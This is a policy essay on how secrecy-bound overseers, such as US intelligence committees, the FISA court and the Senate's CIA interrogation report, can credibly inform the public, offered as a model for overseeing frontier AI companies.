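# Oversight bodies that see secret material and report publicly, as models for frontier AI oversight

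## What an overseer sworn to secrecy can tell the public

Governments and companies keep some information from the public for reasons that most people would accept. A spy agency, for example, would lose its informants if it published their names. But the same secrecy protects officials who have broken the law or done their jobs badly. One common answer is to let a few outsiders see the secret material on condition that they keep it secret. Legislative committees, special courts and independent boards fill this role for intelligence agencies, and committees of independent experts do something similar for clinical trials. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, now raises the same problem, because much of the information an outsider would need to judge these systems is held inside the companies that build them.

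A cleared overseer is an outside person or body that may see an organisation's secret material on condition of keeping it secret. The overseen body is that organisation, which may be an agency, company or trial sponsor. The release authority is whoever must consent before secret material can be made public. It is often the overseen body itself or the government it belongs to.

Classification is a government's formal decision that information needs legal protection as a secret, and declassification is the decision that it no longer does. A clearance is a person's official permission to see classified material. Redaction is the removal of passages from a document before publication. Companies cannot classify information; they protect their secrets through contracts and trade-secret law. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks (2020) cites an American executive order that bars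 officials from using classification to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative mistakes, or to save anyone from embarrassment. She takes the ban as a sign that officials had classified information for these reasons.

### The verification problem

The American system of cleared oversight dates from the 1970s, after two congressional inquiries, the Church and Pike Committees, reported on the conduct of the intelligence agencies. Congress set up an intelligence committee in each chamber and created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges hear the government's surveillance applications in secret. In return, the agencies kept wide powers. Deeks calls the public's position under this bargain "transitive trust". Citizens cannot inspect the agencies, but they trust the committees and the court, which can.

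Citizens cannot inspect the committee's work either. If the committee announces that all is well, the public cannot tell whether the agency is behaving properly, or whether the committee missed something or was too friendly with the agency to look hard. By the early 2000s the surveillance court had apparently refused one application out of more than 10,000. That could mean that the judges approved anything or that government lawyers brought only strong cases, and the refusal rate alone is not enough to tell which.

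In *Who Holds the Balance?*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar (2009) explains why he thinks the problem has no institutional solution. He imagines a country, Peacestan, whose government announces that its neighbour Warstan is about to invade and that citizens must accept a curfew. Whether the curfew is justified depends on how serious the threat is. Sagar calls this a first-order judgment, which anybody may attempt. But the evidence is secret, so somebody must also make a second-order judgment about how much harm publishing it would cause. Modern democracies leave the second judgment to the executive, so when citizens suspect the government of exaggerating the threat, that same government decides whether they can see the evidence.

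Sagar argues that an oversight committee "replicates rather than eliminates the fear of abuse". Someone still has to decide what may be made public, and outsiders can audit that decision-maker only if the decision-maker cooperates.

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar doubts that a court or a panel of experts could settle disputes between the president and Congress over access to secrets. He gives three reasons, which he repeats in a short article, *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"* (2013). First, an arbitrator would need deep political knowledge to tell a cover-up from, for example, delicate diplomacy that the president wants to keep from an indiscreet legislator. Second, it would have to weigh harms and benefits that nobody can measure objectively. Third, once its rulings mattered, political forces would try to capture it, and because its proceedings would be secret, citizens couldn't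 find out whether it had been captured.

The last reason matters most here. It applies to every cleared overseer, whereas the first two apply only to a body that rules on who may see what. A review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books quotes Sagar making the same point about a small core group of legislators, who would fall under suspicion because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view".

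Sagar wrote this before Edward Snowden disclosed some of the surveillance operations of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, in 2013. The surveillance court had approved those operations and soon came under criticism itself, which Sagar took as confirmation. The episode does confirm that a secret overseer can lose the public's confidence quickly, but that can happen even to an overseer that judged well. The law professor Steve Vladeck, replying to Sagar in Just Security's *Espionage Porn and Democratic Platitudes*, drew the narrower lesson that the accommodation Congress reached in the 1970s had broken down. On that reading, the fault may lie in that particular arrangement rather than in secret oversight generally.

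Sagar's own remedy, which he calls "bitter medicine", is for officials to leak. He thinks an official may justifiably break the law to reveal an abuse of power, provided the evidence is clear, the disclosure is as limited as possible and the danger to the public is not disproportionate.

The best reply to Sagar's doubts about reviewers is the record of past reviews. Sagar claimed that officials who review other officials' secrecy decisions have no particular incentive to favour openness. Aftergood (2014), who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, answered him in a review also titled *Secrets and Leaks*. He pointed to an appeals panel inside the executive branch that reviews agencies' classification decisions. Between 1996 and 2012 it overturned the agency's decision completely in 27% of cases and partly in another 41%. He also cited the 1992 law on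 records of the Kennedy assassination, under which independent review led to the release of millions of pages, often over the agencies' objections.

These figures seriously weaken Sagar's claim about incentives, but they do less to weaken his point about verification. The public can read the documents released when the panel overrules an agency, but has only the panel's word when it sides with the agency. The panel also rules only on secrets that somebody knew enough about to contest. Still, Sagar himself allowed in 2009 that some arrangements may limit abuse better than others and that comparing them could be useful, so oversight may have value even if the public can never fully verify it.

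### Deeks's surrogates

Deeks starts from the same difficulty but is more hopeful. Her "secrecy surrogates" are people or bodies that see secrets in the public's place. A surrogate can judge whether the government is keeping too much secret and whether the secret activity is lawful and competent.

She finds the traditional surrogates weak. Members of the intelligence committees get little credit for work that voters cannot see, and some would rather not know about a programme that may go wrong. The House committee had about two dozen staff to oversee an intelligence workforce of 107,000 in 2017. Ordinary courts hear only cases that someone brings, and tend to defer to the government on security.

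So Deeks adds technology companies, state and city governments, and foreign allies as watchers, because the US government needs their help. A company that defends its own network against an attack has its own evidence about who did it, and can tell when the official account is poorly supported. Officials who want that company's cooperation have to persuade it. The result is a group of watchers with different motives who all observe one government, which Deeks calls a "synopticon," a word she borrows from the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith.

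Neal Katyal, another legal scholar, objected to Goldsmith that nobody can know in advance whether or when checks of this kind will operate, and Deeks takes the objection seriously. The government also chooses what each watcher sees, and could hold back whole areas without anyone noticing. Deeks answers that officials who expect scrutiny somewhere will put their work in order beforehand, even if they cannot tell which piece the watchers will challenge. This is plausible for work that officials expect to share, but gives little comfort about work they intend to withhold. Deeks also calls her conclusions tentative because unclassified evidence about what surrogates achieve is hard to get, so scholars face the verification problem as well as citizens.

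Her surrogates can challenge the government without revealing anything, which she counts as an advantage over leakers, but this also means the public may never hear about a surrogate's excellent work. An essay in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, argued that reformers often demand transparency in place of accountability, when transparency is only one means to it. That criticism is fair, but if an overseer is supposed to give the public grounds for confidence, some information has to become public.

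### What comes out

The fullest account an overseer can publish is a redacted report, which gives readers facts and reasoning with gaps. Published reasons let outsiders check the work, as Deeks (2019) notes in *Secret Reason-Giving* of judges' opinions, which let the public and higher courts assess the quality of their decisions. A redacted report gives part of that benefit, and how much depends on who chose the redactions. Sagar warned in 2009 that an executive in control of secrets can publish selected pieces to build support for the policies it prefers. A body that approves the release of an overseer's report can do the same by choosing what to redact.

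A bare conclusion, such as "the programme is lawful" or "we found no evidence of misuse", tells the public much less than one published with its reasoning. Readers cannot check how the overseer reached it, so they must rely on the overseer's reputation and independence. An overseer can truthfully say "we found no evidence" whether it searched every file or none.

Sometimes the overseer publishes only a recommendation, such as that an agency should change a procedure or that a clinical trial should continue. It does not have to disclose the facts behind the recommendation, although outsiders may be able to infer some of them. A recommendation has practical value because people can often see later whether the overseen body followed it.

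An overseer may say nothing because it found nothing, because the release authority refused consent, or because it never looked. The public can learn something from that silence only when it had reason to expect a statement.

### When a reassurance is worth something

Suppose a town lies below a dam whose owner keeps the inspection records secret. The townspeople think there is a one-in-five chance the dam is unsafe. They appoint an engineer, who promises secrecy, reads the records, and announces that she has found no cause for concern.

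Suppose she always gives this reassurance when a dam is safe, and also gives it for one unsafe dam in ten, because even a careful reader misses some faults. Of 100 towns in this position, 80 have safe dams and hear the reassurance. The other 20 have unsafe dams, and two of them hear it too. So two of the 82 reassured towns are in danger, and the risk for a reassured town has fallen from 20% to about 2.4%.

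If the owner instead writes the statement, and the engineer's contract obliges her to sign it whatever she finds, all 100 towns hear the same sentence and 20 of them are still in danger. The townspeople learn nothing from it, and any who don't know about the contract will be far calmer than they should be.

How much a listener learns from a reassuring statement depends on how much more likely it would be if the facts were good than if they were bad. A gag can reduce that difference, but so can missing records or fear of losing work. If the owner hands over half the records and the engineer misses half the unsafe dams as a result, ten of the 90 reassured towns are in danger, or about 11%. The figure could be the same if she saw every record but feared for her next contract. Her signature can still be informative even if she isn't allowed to publish a warning, as long as she may decline to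 sign and the townspeople know that a statement was due. They would then have reason for alarm if it were missing.

### Five questions for any overseer

The example suggests what to find out about a real overseer before relying on what it tells the public.

1. What did the overseer see? An overseer can hardly ask for a file it has never heard of. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, distinguishes government secrets by how many people know that they exist, and the deepest are those whose very existence a small group of similar officials conceals from everyone else. Even known material can take time to reach an overseer: Deeks reports that Congress waited almost a year to see the rules for the US military's offensive cyber operations.

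2. Who was the release authority? This covers the power to redact and delay, as well as the power to refuse publication altogether.

3. Who could remove or defund the overseer? Formal dismissal is only part of it. Deeks observes that legislators may go easy on the executive for fear of losing intelligence that it shares at its own discretion, and that companies with government contracts may do so to keep the contracts.

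4. Did its public statements hold up when more came out? This is the nearest thing to a direct test, but it works only where more did come out. Sagar points out that the executive can block hindsight too, by refusing to declassify, and that partisanship can spoil the judgment even when the facts are available. The cases open to testing probably lean towards programmes that ended in a leak or a scandal.

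5. Did secrets leak? Fear of leaks is a standard reason for keeping overseers out, and Deeks concedes that every additional person who knows a secret adds to the risk. She knew of no high-profile leak by her new surrogates as of 2020. A clean record of this kind should count for more when the overseer saw a great deal, since a panel that learns almost nothing has almost nothing to leak.

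## The Senate report on CIA detention and interrogation

In December 2014 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published a summary of its investigation into the CIA's secret prisons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agency held at least 119 people at sites abroad. It subjected some of them to what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", including waterboarding, which simulates drowning, and days without sleep. The committee's staff had read millions of pages of secret records, so the case is a good test of how much a well-informed overseer with security clearance can publish. It is also an awkward case because the CIA, the agency being overseen, led the decisions about what the public could read.

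### What the briefings left out

The CIA gave Congress 40 briefings between 2002 and 2009, according to CNN's *CIA Torture Report Fast Facts* (2021). But Senator Dianne Feinstein, who became chairman of the Senate committee in 2009, told the Senate on the day the report was published that only the committee's chairman and vice chairman had heard any details before September 2006 (Feinstein, 2014, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*).

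Senator Jay Rockefeller, who spoke in the same debate as Feinstein, had been the committee's vice chairman from 2003. He recalled 45-minute briefings at the White House with a flip chart. After one briefing, officials told him and the chairman not to discuss it with each other in the car going back. He could not consult the committee's staff or, at times, even his own lawyer. He concluded that the administration held the briefings so that it could later claim to have "fully briefed Congress". The committee's other members first heard of the techniques on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush told the country about the prisons.

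The investigation began after the New York Times reported in December 2007 that CIA officers had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told the committee that he would have handed over the tapes if it had asked for them, but the committee had not known they existed. Hayden offered it the cables, or written messages, that officers had sent about the sessions, and called them a more than adequate substitute.

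Four staff members, two from each party, read the cables. By early 2009 they had a summary, which described round-the-clock brutality and differed starkly from Hayden's testimony. In March the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole programme.

### A reading room at the CIA

The CIA would not let the records leave its premises. Neal Higgins, the agency's head of congressional affairs, later said in a sworn statement that the CIA had set up an electronic reading room at one of its own facilities, with a separate network drive where the committee's staff could write and store their drafts (*Declaration of Neal Higgins*, 2015).

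The committee and the CIA settled the terms by letter in May and June 2009, and the Second Circuit's *Cox v. Dep't of Justice* (2024) quotes the main ones. Anything the staff wrote on the drive belonged to the committee. The CIA could not copy or use it without written permission, and had to restrict its own employees' access to the system. Judge Pillard describes a concession by the committee in *Musgrave v. Warner* (2024). Years before it had a report, the committee agreed that any report would carry the highest classification of any document behind it, and that it would send any version meant for the public to the CIA for classification review and "if necessary, redaction".

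In return, the staff saw more than 6.3 million pages, including emails, internal chat messages and inspector general reports. But the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Torture Report* notes that the CIA told the committee its retention policies prevented it from producing all the emails requested. Rockefeller also complained that the White House was withholding more than 9,000 documents without giving a reason.

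The committee approved the full report by 9 votes to 6 on 13 December 2012. The CIA sent its comments six months later. Feinstein had promised to correct any error the agency identified, and by her account the committee corrected one bullet point.

Relations were already bad, and in March 2014 they broke down in public. Feinstein accused the CIA of deleting files and illegally searching the committee's computers, according to KVCR's *Report Says CIA Misled Congress, White House On Interrogation Program* (2014), while the CIA accused her staff of improperly removing classified documents from a government network. Agency officers even reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, a report that had no factual basis according to *Senators to Obama*, an angry opinion article in The Nation. John Brennan, by then the CIA's director, denied the search, but the agency's inspector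 general later found that CIA employees had improperly entered the committee's part of the network, and Brennan apologised.

Rockefeller told the Senate he believed the search was meant to keep the committee from knowing about an internal CIA review. The review had reached some of the same conclusions as the committee and contradicted the agency's public statements. President Obama said he still had "full confidence" in Brennan. The terms set by letter in 2009 clearly forbade this kind of intrusion, but the committee was working on the CIA's computers in the CIA's building and had no practical way to enforce them.

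### The CIA reviews a report about the CIA

On 3 April 2014 the committee voted to seek declassification of the executive summary, findings and conclusions. Press reports at the time put the vote at 11 to 3, though Feinstein later told the Senate it was 12 to 3. She held back the full report, about 6,700 pages long, because reviewing it would have delayed the summary.

A president can declassify anything, so in principle the White House had the authority to release the report. Feinstein asked it to lead the declassification review because the prisons had been a covert programme under presidential authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Countering CIA's Conflict of Interest in Declassification* supported her, calling the CIA's position "awkward and untenable" because the agency would be deciding whether to release evidence of its own brutality. The article also acknowledged that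 the CIA had produced most of the secrets in the report, and that White House staff were unlikely to know the records well enough to judge them alone. The White House let the CIA lead the review, and the Director of National Intelligence formally issued the result.

The version that came back on 1 August had 15% of the text blacked out. Feinstein refused to publish it because the redactions would "eliminate or obscure key facts" behind the findings. Senator Martin Heinrich, another member, said, "Try reading a novel with fifteen percent of the words blacked out." Senator Carl Levin noticed that the CIA wanted to remove information that was already public.

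One dispute was over the pseudonyms the committee had used for CIA officers. The CIA wanted to black them out, although a committee aide told The Intercept, an investigative news site, that the agency itself had supplied them. The CIA's spokesman argued that a pseudonym gives little protection once a reader can connect it with dates, places and other details about the same officer. This was a reasonable concern, because a foreign intelligence service could use such details to identify the officer. But the public also needed those connections, because without a consistent name, readers can't tell whether an officer responsible for one disaster was involved in another. Rockefeller's complaints on publication day suggest that the CIA mostly won this argument, although the report kept the pseudonyms Swigert and Dunbar for the two outside contractors who had designed the techniques.

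Four months of bargaining followed. The White House counsel, Neil Eggleston, wrote that the two sides had worked through more than 400 of the committee's requests and that over 93% of the final version was declassified. By that figure, the redacted share had fallen from 15% to less than 7%.

This was a real gain, and the committee could make it because it had written the report and knew what each redaction hid. It could argue about each deletion and take its complaints to the White House, whereas someone who asks an agency for an unseen document has to guess whether a redaction is justified.

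The percentages still make the process look better than it was. J. William Leonard, who had overseen the classification system under President Bush, wrote that the CIA typically opened with "the most ridiculous position" and then settled for one that was merely outrageous. If the CIA's first proposal was inflated, halving the redactions proves little. The committee also rewrote parts of the summary during the talks so that the executive would release it, and the percentages don't count those changes. Rockefeller said that in some places the White House wanted even the redaction marks removed, so that readers would not know anything was missing. The summary, at about 500 pages, is also only around a thirteenth of the length of the full report.

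Congress had created an independent panel of people from outside government, the Public Interest Declassification Board, and since 2010 congressional committees had been able to ask it to review disputed classifications. The board could only advise the president, but its advice might have made it easier for him to overrule the CIA. As of April 2014, no committee had asked for such a review.

### Two ways around the CIA

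The committee could also take the stronger step of publishing classified information against the executive's wishes. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee in 1976, sets out the procedure. The committee votes for disclosure and notifies the president, who has five days to object in writing. If he objects, the committee can refer the dispute to the full Senate, which can vote to publish anyway.

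A single senator could also have made the report public, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Senate can still punish its own members, though, and Resolution 400 forbids them to disclose the committee's secrets outside its procedure.

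The committee used neither power, probably for several reasons. Section 8 is useful when a president refuses consent, but Obama publicly supported releasing the summary. The disagreement was over 15% of the words, which would have been hard to put to a vote of 100 senators, most of whom had not read the rest. The committee had also promised in 2009 to go through the CIA's review, and it would need the agency's cooperation for later inquiries. Little time was left before Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2015. The Intercept reported fears that the CIA was stalling until then, which the agency strongly denied.

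Feinstein's own speech shows how far the committee accepted the outcome. Before telling the Senate that the CIA had deployed officers with histories of violence and abusive treatment of others, she warned that the agency's redactions limited what she could say on the subject. She accepted that limit even though the Constitution protected whatever she said on the Senate floor.

### What the CIA had told its overseers

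The summary contains 20 findings and conclusions, which Feinstein sorted into four groups: the interrogation techniques were not an effective way of getting intelligence, the CIA gave inaccurate information about them, it managed the programme badly, and it treated detainees far worse than it had admitted.

The CIA had defended the techniques by saying they produced "otherwise unavailable" information that saved lives. To test this, the staff traced 20 successes the CIA had cited through the records. In every case at least one of three things was true: the government already had the information from another source, the detainee's statements had played no part in the success, or the plot was imaginary or no real threat.

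The findings about inaccurate information bear most directly on oversight. At the 2006 briefing, Hayden mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented the techniques as clinical and minimally harmful. The cables recorded that interrogators questioned one man, Abu Zubaydah, nearly continuously for 17 days in August 2002. The CIA had assured the Justice Department that interrogators would start with the mildest methods and avoid excessive repetition. The department's lawyers relied on those assurances when they approved the techniques, but the committee found that interrogators did not consistently honor any of them. In 2004, after photographs emerged of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, a senior CIA official, John McLaughlin, testified that the agency's interrogations were nothing like that abuse. Feinstein called his testimony false.

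The committee also found that the CIA had misled its own inspector general, and it found no CIA record of a full briefing of President Bush on the techniques before April 2006. Several parts of government were supposed to oversee the programme, but they all relied on the CIA for their facts. Each could have trusted the others' approval without anyone having checked those facts. Some CIA officers acknowledged internally that the agency's statements were wrong, but the committee learned this only by reading their messages.

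### The missing interviews

In its 2013 response, the CIA admitted management failures but maintained that it had corrected them by early 2003, whereas the committee thought they lasted until the programme ended. The agency did not accept the committee's criticism of the programme's effectiveness. Brennan said that interrogations of detainees who had undergone the techniques "did produce intelligence" that helped to stop attacks and save lives.

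Brennan's statement and the committee's finding do not fully contradict each other. Feinstein claimed that the coercion had not yielded important information that was unavailable elsewhere, and she explicitly denied claiming that detainees had provided no intelligence. A detainee could provide useful information after being waterboarded without the waterboarding being the reason. Brennan's wording leaves that possibility open, so it is a much weaker claim than the CIA's original justification.

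Republican members had stronger objections. Six of the seven on the committee signed a dissent, quoted by CNN, in which they wrote, "We have no doubt that the CIA's detention program saved lives". They had not taken part in the study, and one complaint against it was that the investigators had interviewed nobody. That complaint is serious because a cable contains what an officer chose to write down at the time, and the officer might have been able to explain a decision that looks indefensible on paper.

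Feinstein blamed the Justice Department. In August 2009 the attorney general had widened a criminal inquiry under a special prosecutor, John Durham, to cover the treatment of detainees. The committee's senior Republican, Kit Bond, withdrew his party's staff from the study, citing that inquiry. The Justice Department would not coordinate with the committee, so anyone who talked to the staff risked further legal trouble, and the CIA would not tell its employees to cooperate.

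She argued that the report was reliable anyway, because records made at the time do not depend on ten-year-old memories. CIA leaders had given their side in hearings and in the written response. The staff also had notes or transcripts of interviews that the CIA's inspector general and oral historians had conducted with many of the main figures, including George Tenet, the director during most of the interrogations.

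This is a good answer to the charge that the committee never heard the CIA's side, but it is less convincing on events that nobody recorded, as a disclosure in 2026 illustrates. The CIA had always maintained that it waterboarded three men, none of them in Afghanistan. Savage reports in *CIA waterboarded more than it admitted, FBI interview suggests* that, after a lawsuit by the New York Times, the government released an FBI summary of a 2012 interview with a former CIA translator. The translator said he had seen a man he called "Bahir" strapped to a board and tilted into water, apparently at a CIA prison near Kabul.

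The committee had a photograph of a waterboard at that prison, surrounded by buckets, but the CIA had no record of using one there and could not explain the picture. IBTimes UK's *CIA May Have Waterboarded More Detainees Than Previously Admitted* rightly cautions that the interview does not prove a fourth case. Still, an eyewitness described such a scene to the FBI the same year the committee finished its report, and the Justice Department was not sharing its evidence. On this point, at least, the missing interviews may have made the report too favorable to the CIA. The report's main conclusions do not depend on the number of men waterboarded.

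### The suits for the full report

Feinstein wanted officials to study the full report so that nobody would repeat the programme. She sent copies to several agencies and suggested that the CIA use it in training, but hardly anyone seems to have opened it. According to The Intercept's *One Year After the Senate Torture Report, No One's Read It* (2015), the copies at the Justice and State Departments were still in their packaging nearly a month and a half after the summary came out.

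In January 2015 the new Republican chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return every copy. Two days later Feinstein wrote to President Obama asking him to keep them. Obama eventually placed one in his presidential papers, a federal judge ordered that two others be preserved, and some agencies returned theirs in 2017.

Campaigners tried to obtain these copies through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request the records of federal agencies but does not cover Congress. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2013. The ACLU (2017) argued that the report was an executive document because agencies had received it in the course of their official work. An appeals court ruled against the ACLU in 2016, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Douglas Cox, a law professor, brought a similar suit and lost on appeal in August 2024.

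The judges in both cases relied on the 2009 letter, in which the committee had insisted that its drafts and reports were congressional records so that the CIA could not take control of them. The Second Circuit treated that insistence as evidence that Congress meant to keep control of the report. The act therefore did not cover the report, and a clause meant to protect the committee's work from the CIA also prevented the public from obtaining the report under the act.

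The journalist Shawn Musgrave sued the committee itself for the parts of the report that could safely be released, citing a common-law right to see public records. In June 2024 Pillard and two other judges ruled unanimously that the Speech or Debate Clause prevents a court from forcing a committee to hand over its report. The clause would also have protected a senator who published it. Musgrave wrote afterwards in The Intercept that Obama's copy becomes open to requests in 2029. The government could still withhold whatever remains classified then. Until that date, publication depends on the committee or the president.

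### What publication achieved, and what it cost

The report's clearest achievement is the public record it created. The Federation of American Scientists called the summary "an epic act of record preservation", because it quotes CIA documents that might otherwise have stayed secret for decades. The summary sold well as a book, and readers could judge the committee's conclusions for themselves from the dates, the quoted messages and the minority's dissent.

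The report had less effect on the people involved. Durham brought no charges, and his reports are still secret. Obama had already ended the programme by executive order in 2009. The most concrete change came in November 2015, when Congress passed an amendment by Feinstein and Senator John McCain that limited government interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. President Bush had vetoed a similar rule in 2008. The report probably helped the amendment pass, although McCain had been campaigning against torture for a decade.

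Opponents of publication had warned of violence abroad. The government took this seriously enough to tighten security at its overseas posts before the release. *CIA Seeks More Time to Declassify Interrogation Documents* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the CIA's lawyers cited the need for such precautions as a reason for delay. McCain thought violence was possible and perhaps likely, but argued that the world had known about the waterboarding and the secret prisons for years.

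In April 2014, before the official release, the news company McClatchy published a leaked two-page list of the report's findings about the CIA's conduct, according to Robertson in *Leaked Senate torture report conclusions say program 'far worse' than Congress knew*. The committee had just voted to make most of them public.

No major attack is widely known to have resulted from the summary's publication. This is only moderate evidence against the worst predictions, because the extra security may have prevented some violence. Other kinds of damage would be hard for outsiders to see. For example, if a foreign intelligence service began sharing less with the CIA after December 2014, that would be classified.

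## Legislators' public statements tested by later disclosure

The Senate committee worked on its CIA study for more than five years before it published anything. Legislators who know secrets usually have to speak much sooner, often the day after a leak, and they rely on what officials have told them in briefings. Later disclosures about three episodes, in the United States, Britain and Canada, make it possible to compare what such legislators said with the facts.

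A legislator may say something false because officials misled her, or because she never asked for the records that would have corrected her. In other cases, she knows the truth but secrecy rules stop her from telling it. Anyone designing an oversight body needs to know which of these happened. A right to demand documents would help an overseer whom officials had misled, but not one who already knew the facts and could not publish them.

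### The defence of the phone-records programme

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret order of the surveillance court, leaked by Snowden, that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. Since 2006 the court had allowed the NSA to collect phone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law. These records, known as metadata, show which numbers called each other, when, and for how long.

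The next day, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee defended the programme as lawful and carefully overseen in *Feinstein, Chambliss Statement on NSA Phone Records Program* (Feinstein and Chambliss, 2013). They said that the order did not let the government listen to anyone's calls, and that all members of Congress had been able to see detailed information before each vote to renew the law.

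Saxby Chambliss, the vice chairman, went further, telling reporters that the NSA had collected significant information "only on bad guys", according to TheBlaze's *Intelligence Cmte Leaders NSA Has Been Collecting Verizon Phone Records* (2013). The order was not limited to suspects. He added that, to his knowledge, no citizen had complained, which was probably true, but the public had not known about the programme.

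The claim about Congress was wrong for the House of Representatives. The Second Circuit examined it in 2015 in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a suit against the director of national intelligence. In 2010 members could read a briefing paper in a secure room for a limited time, without their staff. In 2011 the Senate committee shared an updated paper with other senators, but the House committee did not share it with other representatives.

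Officials gave a more favourable account. James Cole, the deputy attorney general, said at the Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2013 hearing, *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security*, that the executive had offered to brief any member. A surveillance court opinion in *FISCR 18-01 Amicus Appendix* (2018) also concluded that every member had an opportunity to learn about the programme before the 2011 vote. The Second Circuit's account is more convincing because it specifies who received the papers. Feinstein and Chambliss ran the Senate Intelligence Committee and may not have asked what their House colleagues had done.

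They had better grounds for calling the programme lawful. By July 2013, 14 judges of the surveillance court had approved it 34 times. But the statute allowed the government to demand only records "relevant to an authorized investigation". Government lawyers argued that everybody's records were relevant because the NSA needed the whole collection to search it for the few that mattered. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because it would make almost any collection of records relevant to something. The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, agreed in *United States v. Moalin* (2020), as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, had in 2014. Neither court decided whether the programme also violated the Constitution. Congress had already ended the bulk collection with a law passed in June 2015.

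Legislators and judges had partly relied on each other. The committee's leaders cited the surveillance court as one of the programme's safeguards. The court, in turn, treated Congress's vote to renew Section 215 as a strong reason to keep its own reading of the law. The Second Circuit refused to infer from the vote that Congress had approved that reading, because many members had not known what they were renewing.

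The leaders' assurance about listening was accurate. Ninth Circuit judges read the classified file in Moalin's case and ruled that the programme broke the law, but they also described the records as containing no voice content. This is the clearest example in the episode of legislators who had seen secret material giving the public an accurate reassurance. There are probably others, but a programme that turns out to be as described seldom leads to a lawsuit or an inquiry. This one is easy to check only because other parts of the same statement were disputed in court.

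The statement was also less reassuring than it sounded. The judges quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, as saying, "If you have enough metadata you don't really need content".

### The 54 plots

A week after defending the seven-year-old programme, Feinstein was still waiting for a list of the attacks it had stopped. She told reporters that the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, wanted to be exact and that the committee should have the cases on Monday, according to Common Dreams' *After Closed Door Meeting Senators Toe NSA Line* (2013). The committee may well have heard about individual successes before then, but Feinstein, its chairman, had defended the programme without a full list to check.

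ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces what happened to the number. On 18 June Alexander told the House Intelligence Committee that the NSA's programmes had provided leads that helped to prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events". A week later he said they had "contributed to our understanding" in 54 cases and, in many of them, helped to disrupt plots. His figures combined the collection of phone records with a programme under Section 702, a law that allowed the NSA to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.

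Legislators soon dropped the qualifications. Mike Rogers, the House committee's chairman, told the House that the programmes had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times. Republicans and Democrats on his committee each posted a web page titled "54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection". Representative James Lankford told a town hall meeting that the phone records had interrupted 54 plots in the United States alone.

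Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, requested and read the classified list. He agreed that it showed the value of collecting communications overseas but could not find even "several" plots that the phone records had helped to stop. He raised this with John Inglis, the NSA's deputy director, at the July hearing. Inglis conceded that only 13 of the 54 cases had any connection to the United States, and said the phone records had contributed to 12 of those.

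The phone records could add little to an investigation. In 2009 Najibullah Zazi plotted to bomb the New York subway, and the FBI learned of him through Section 702. The phone records then supplied one accomplice's phone number. Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, admitted that the bureau already knew about the accomplice, but not the number.

Inglis could offer only one case that came close to depending on the phone records, that of Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego. Moalin was one of four men convicted of conspiring to send $10,900 to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. Nobody had accused him of planning an attack in the United States. In October Alexander agreed, when Leahy pressed him, that the 54 cases "were not all plots".

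Even Moalin's case looked weaker after a Ninth Circuit ruling in 2020. Joyce had told the House committee that the FBI could not have reopened a closed investigation of him without the NSA's tip. The judges read the secret applications for the wiretap on Moalin's phone and concluded that the phone records had not been necessary to justify it. They wrote that if officials had created a different impression, that impression was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record".

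The ruling does not quite prove that Joyce's statement was false. The court was deciding whether the phone records had tainted the evidence at trial, and it did not say why the FBI reopened the case. Its conclusion also helped the prosecution, because the judges let the convictions stand on the grounds that the records had made no difference to the wiretap. The public has to take the judges' word for what the file contains, but they had ruled against the government on the programme's legality and had no obvious reason to play down its usefulness.

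Officials share the blame for the inflated figure. A slide at one of Alexander's talks read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED", and a spokeswoman for Representative Jim Langevin, a member of the House committee, said he had relied on information from the NSA. But in its declassified chart, the agency claimed only that the programmes had contributed to the government's understanding in 54 cases and "in many cases" had enabled the government to disrupt events. Several legislators turned this into a stronger claim on their own. Leahy avoided the mistake by asking what the phone records had achieved separately, which other members could also have asked.

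### What Wyden and Udall could say

Two members of the Senate intelligence committee had tried to warn the public years earlier. In May 2011, when the Senate was about to extend the Patriot Act for four years, one of them, the Democrat Ron Wyden, told his colleagues that there were "two PATRIOT Acts in America" (Congressional Record, *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law*, 2011). The first was the text anyone could read, and the second was the government's secret interpretation of it. In *Statement of Senator Wyden On Patriot Act Reauthorization* (2011), he predicted that when Americans discovered the second, "they will be stunned and they will be angry".

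With Mark Udall and two other Democrats, Senator Wyden proposed an amendment that would have made the attorney general publish the official interpretation, as his office's *Amendment Requires Government to End Practice of Secretly Interpreting Law* (2011) explains. Wyden would not describe the interpretation himself. In an interview reposted in Infowarrior's *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*, he replied that he "can't answer" specific questions about it. In March 2012 he and Udall wrote to the attorney general, Eric Holder, that most Americans would be "stunned" by the details. This time they named Section 215 and the secret court opinions that interpreted it, according to Common Dreams' *Senators Attack Government's Use of Patriot Act* (2012).

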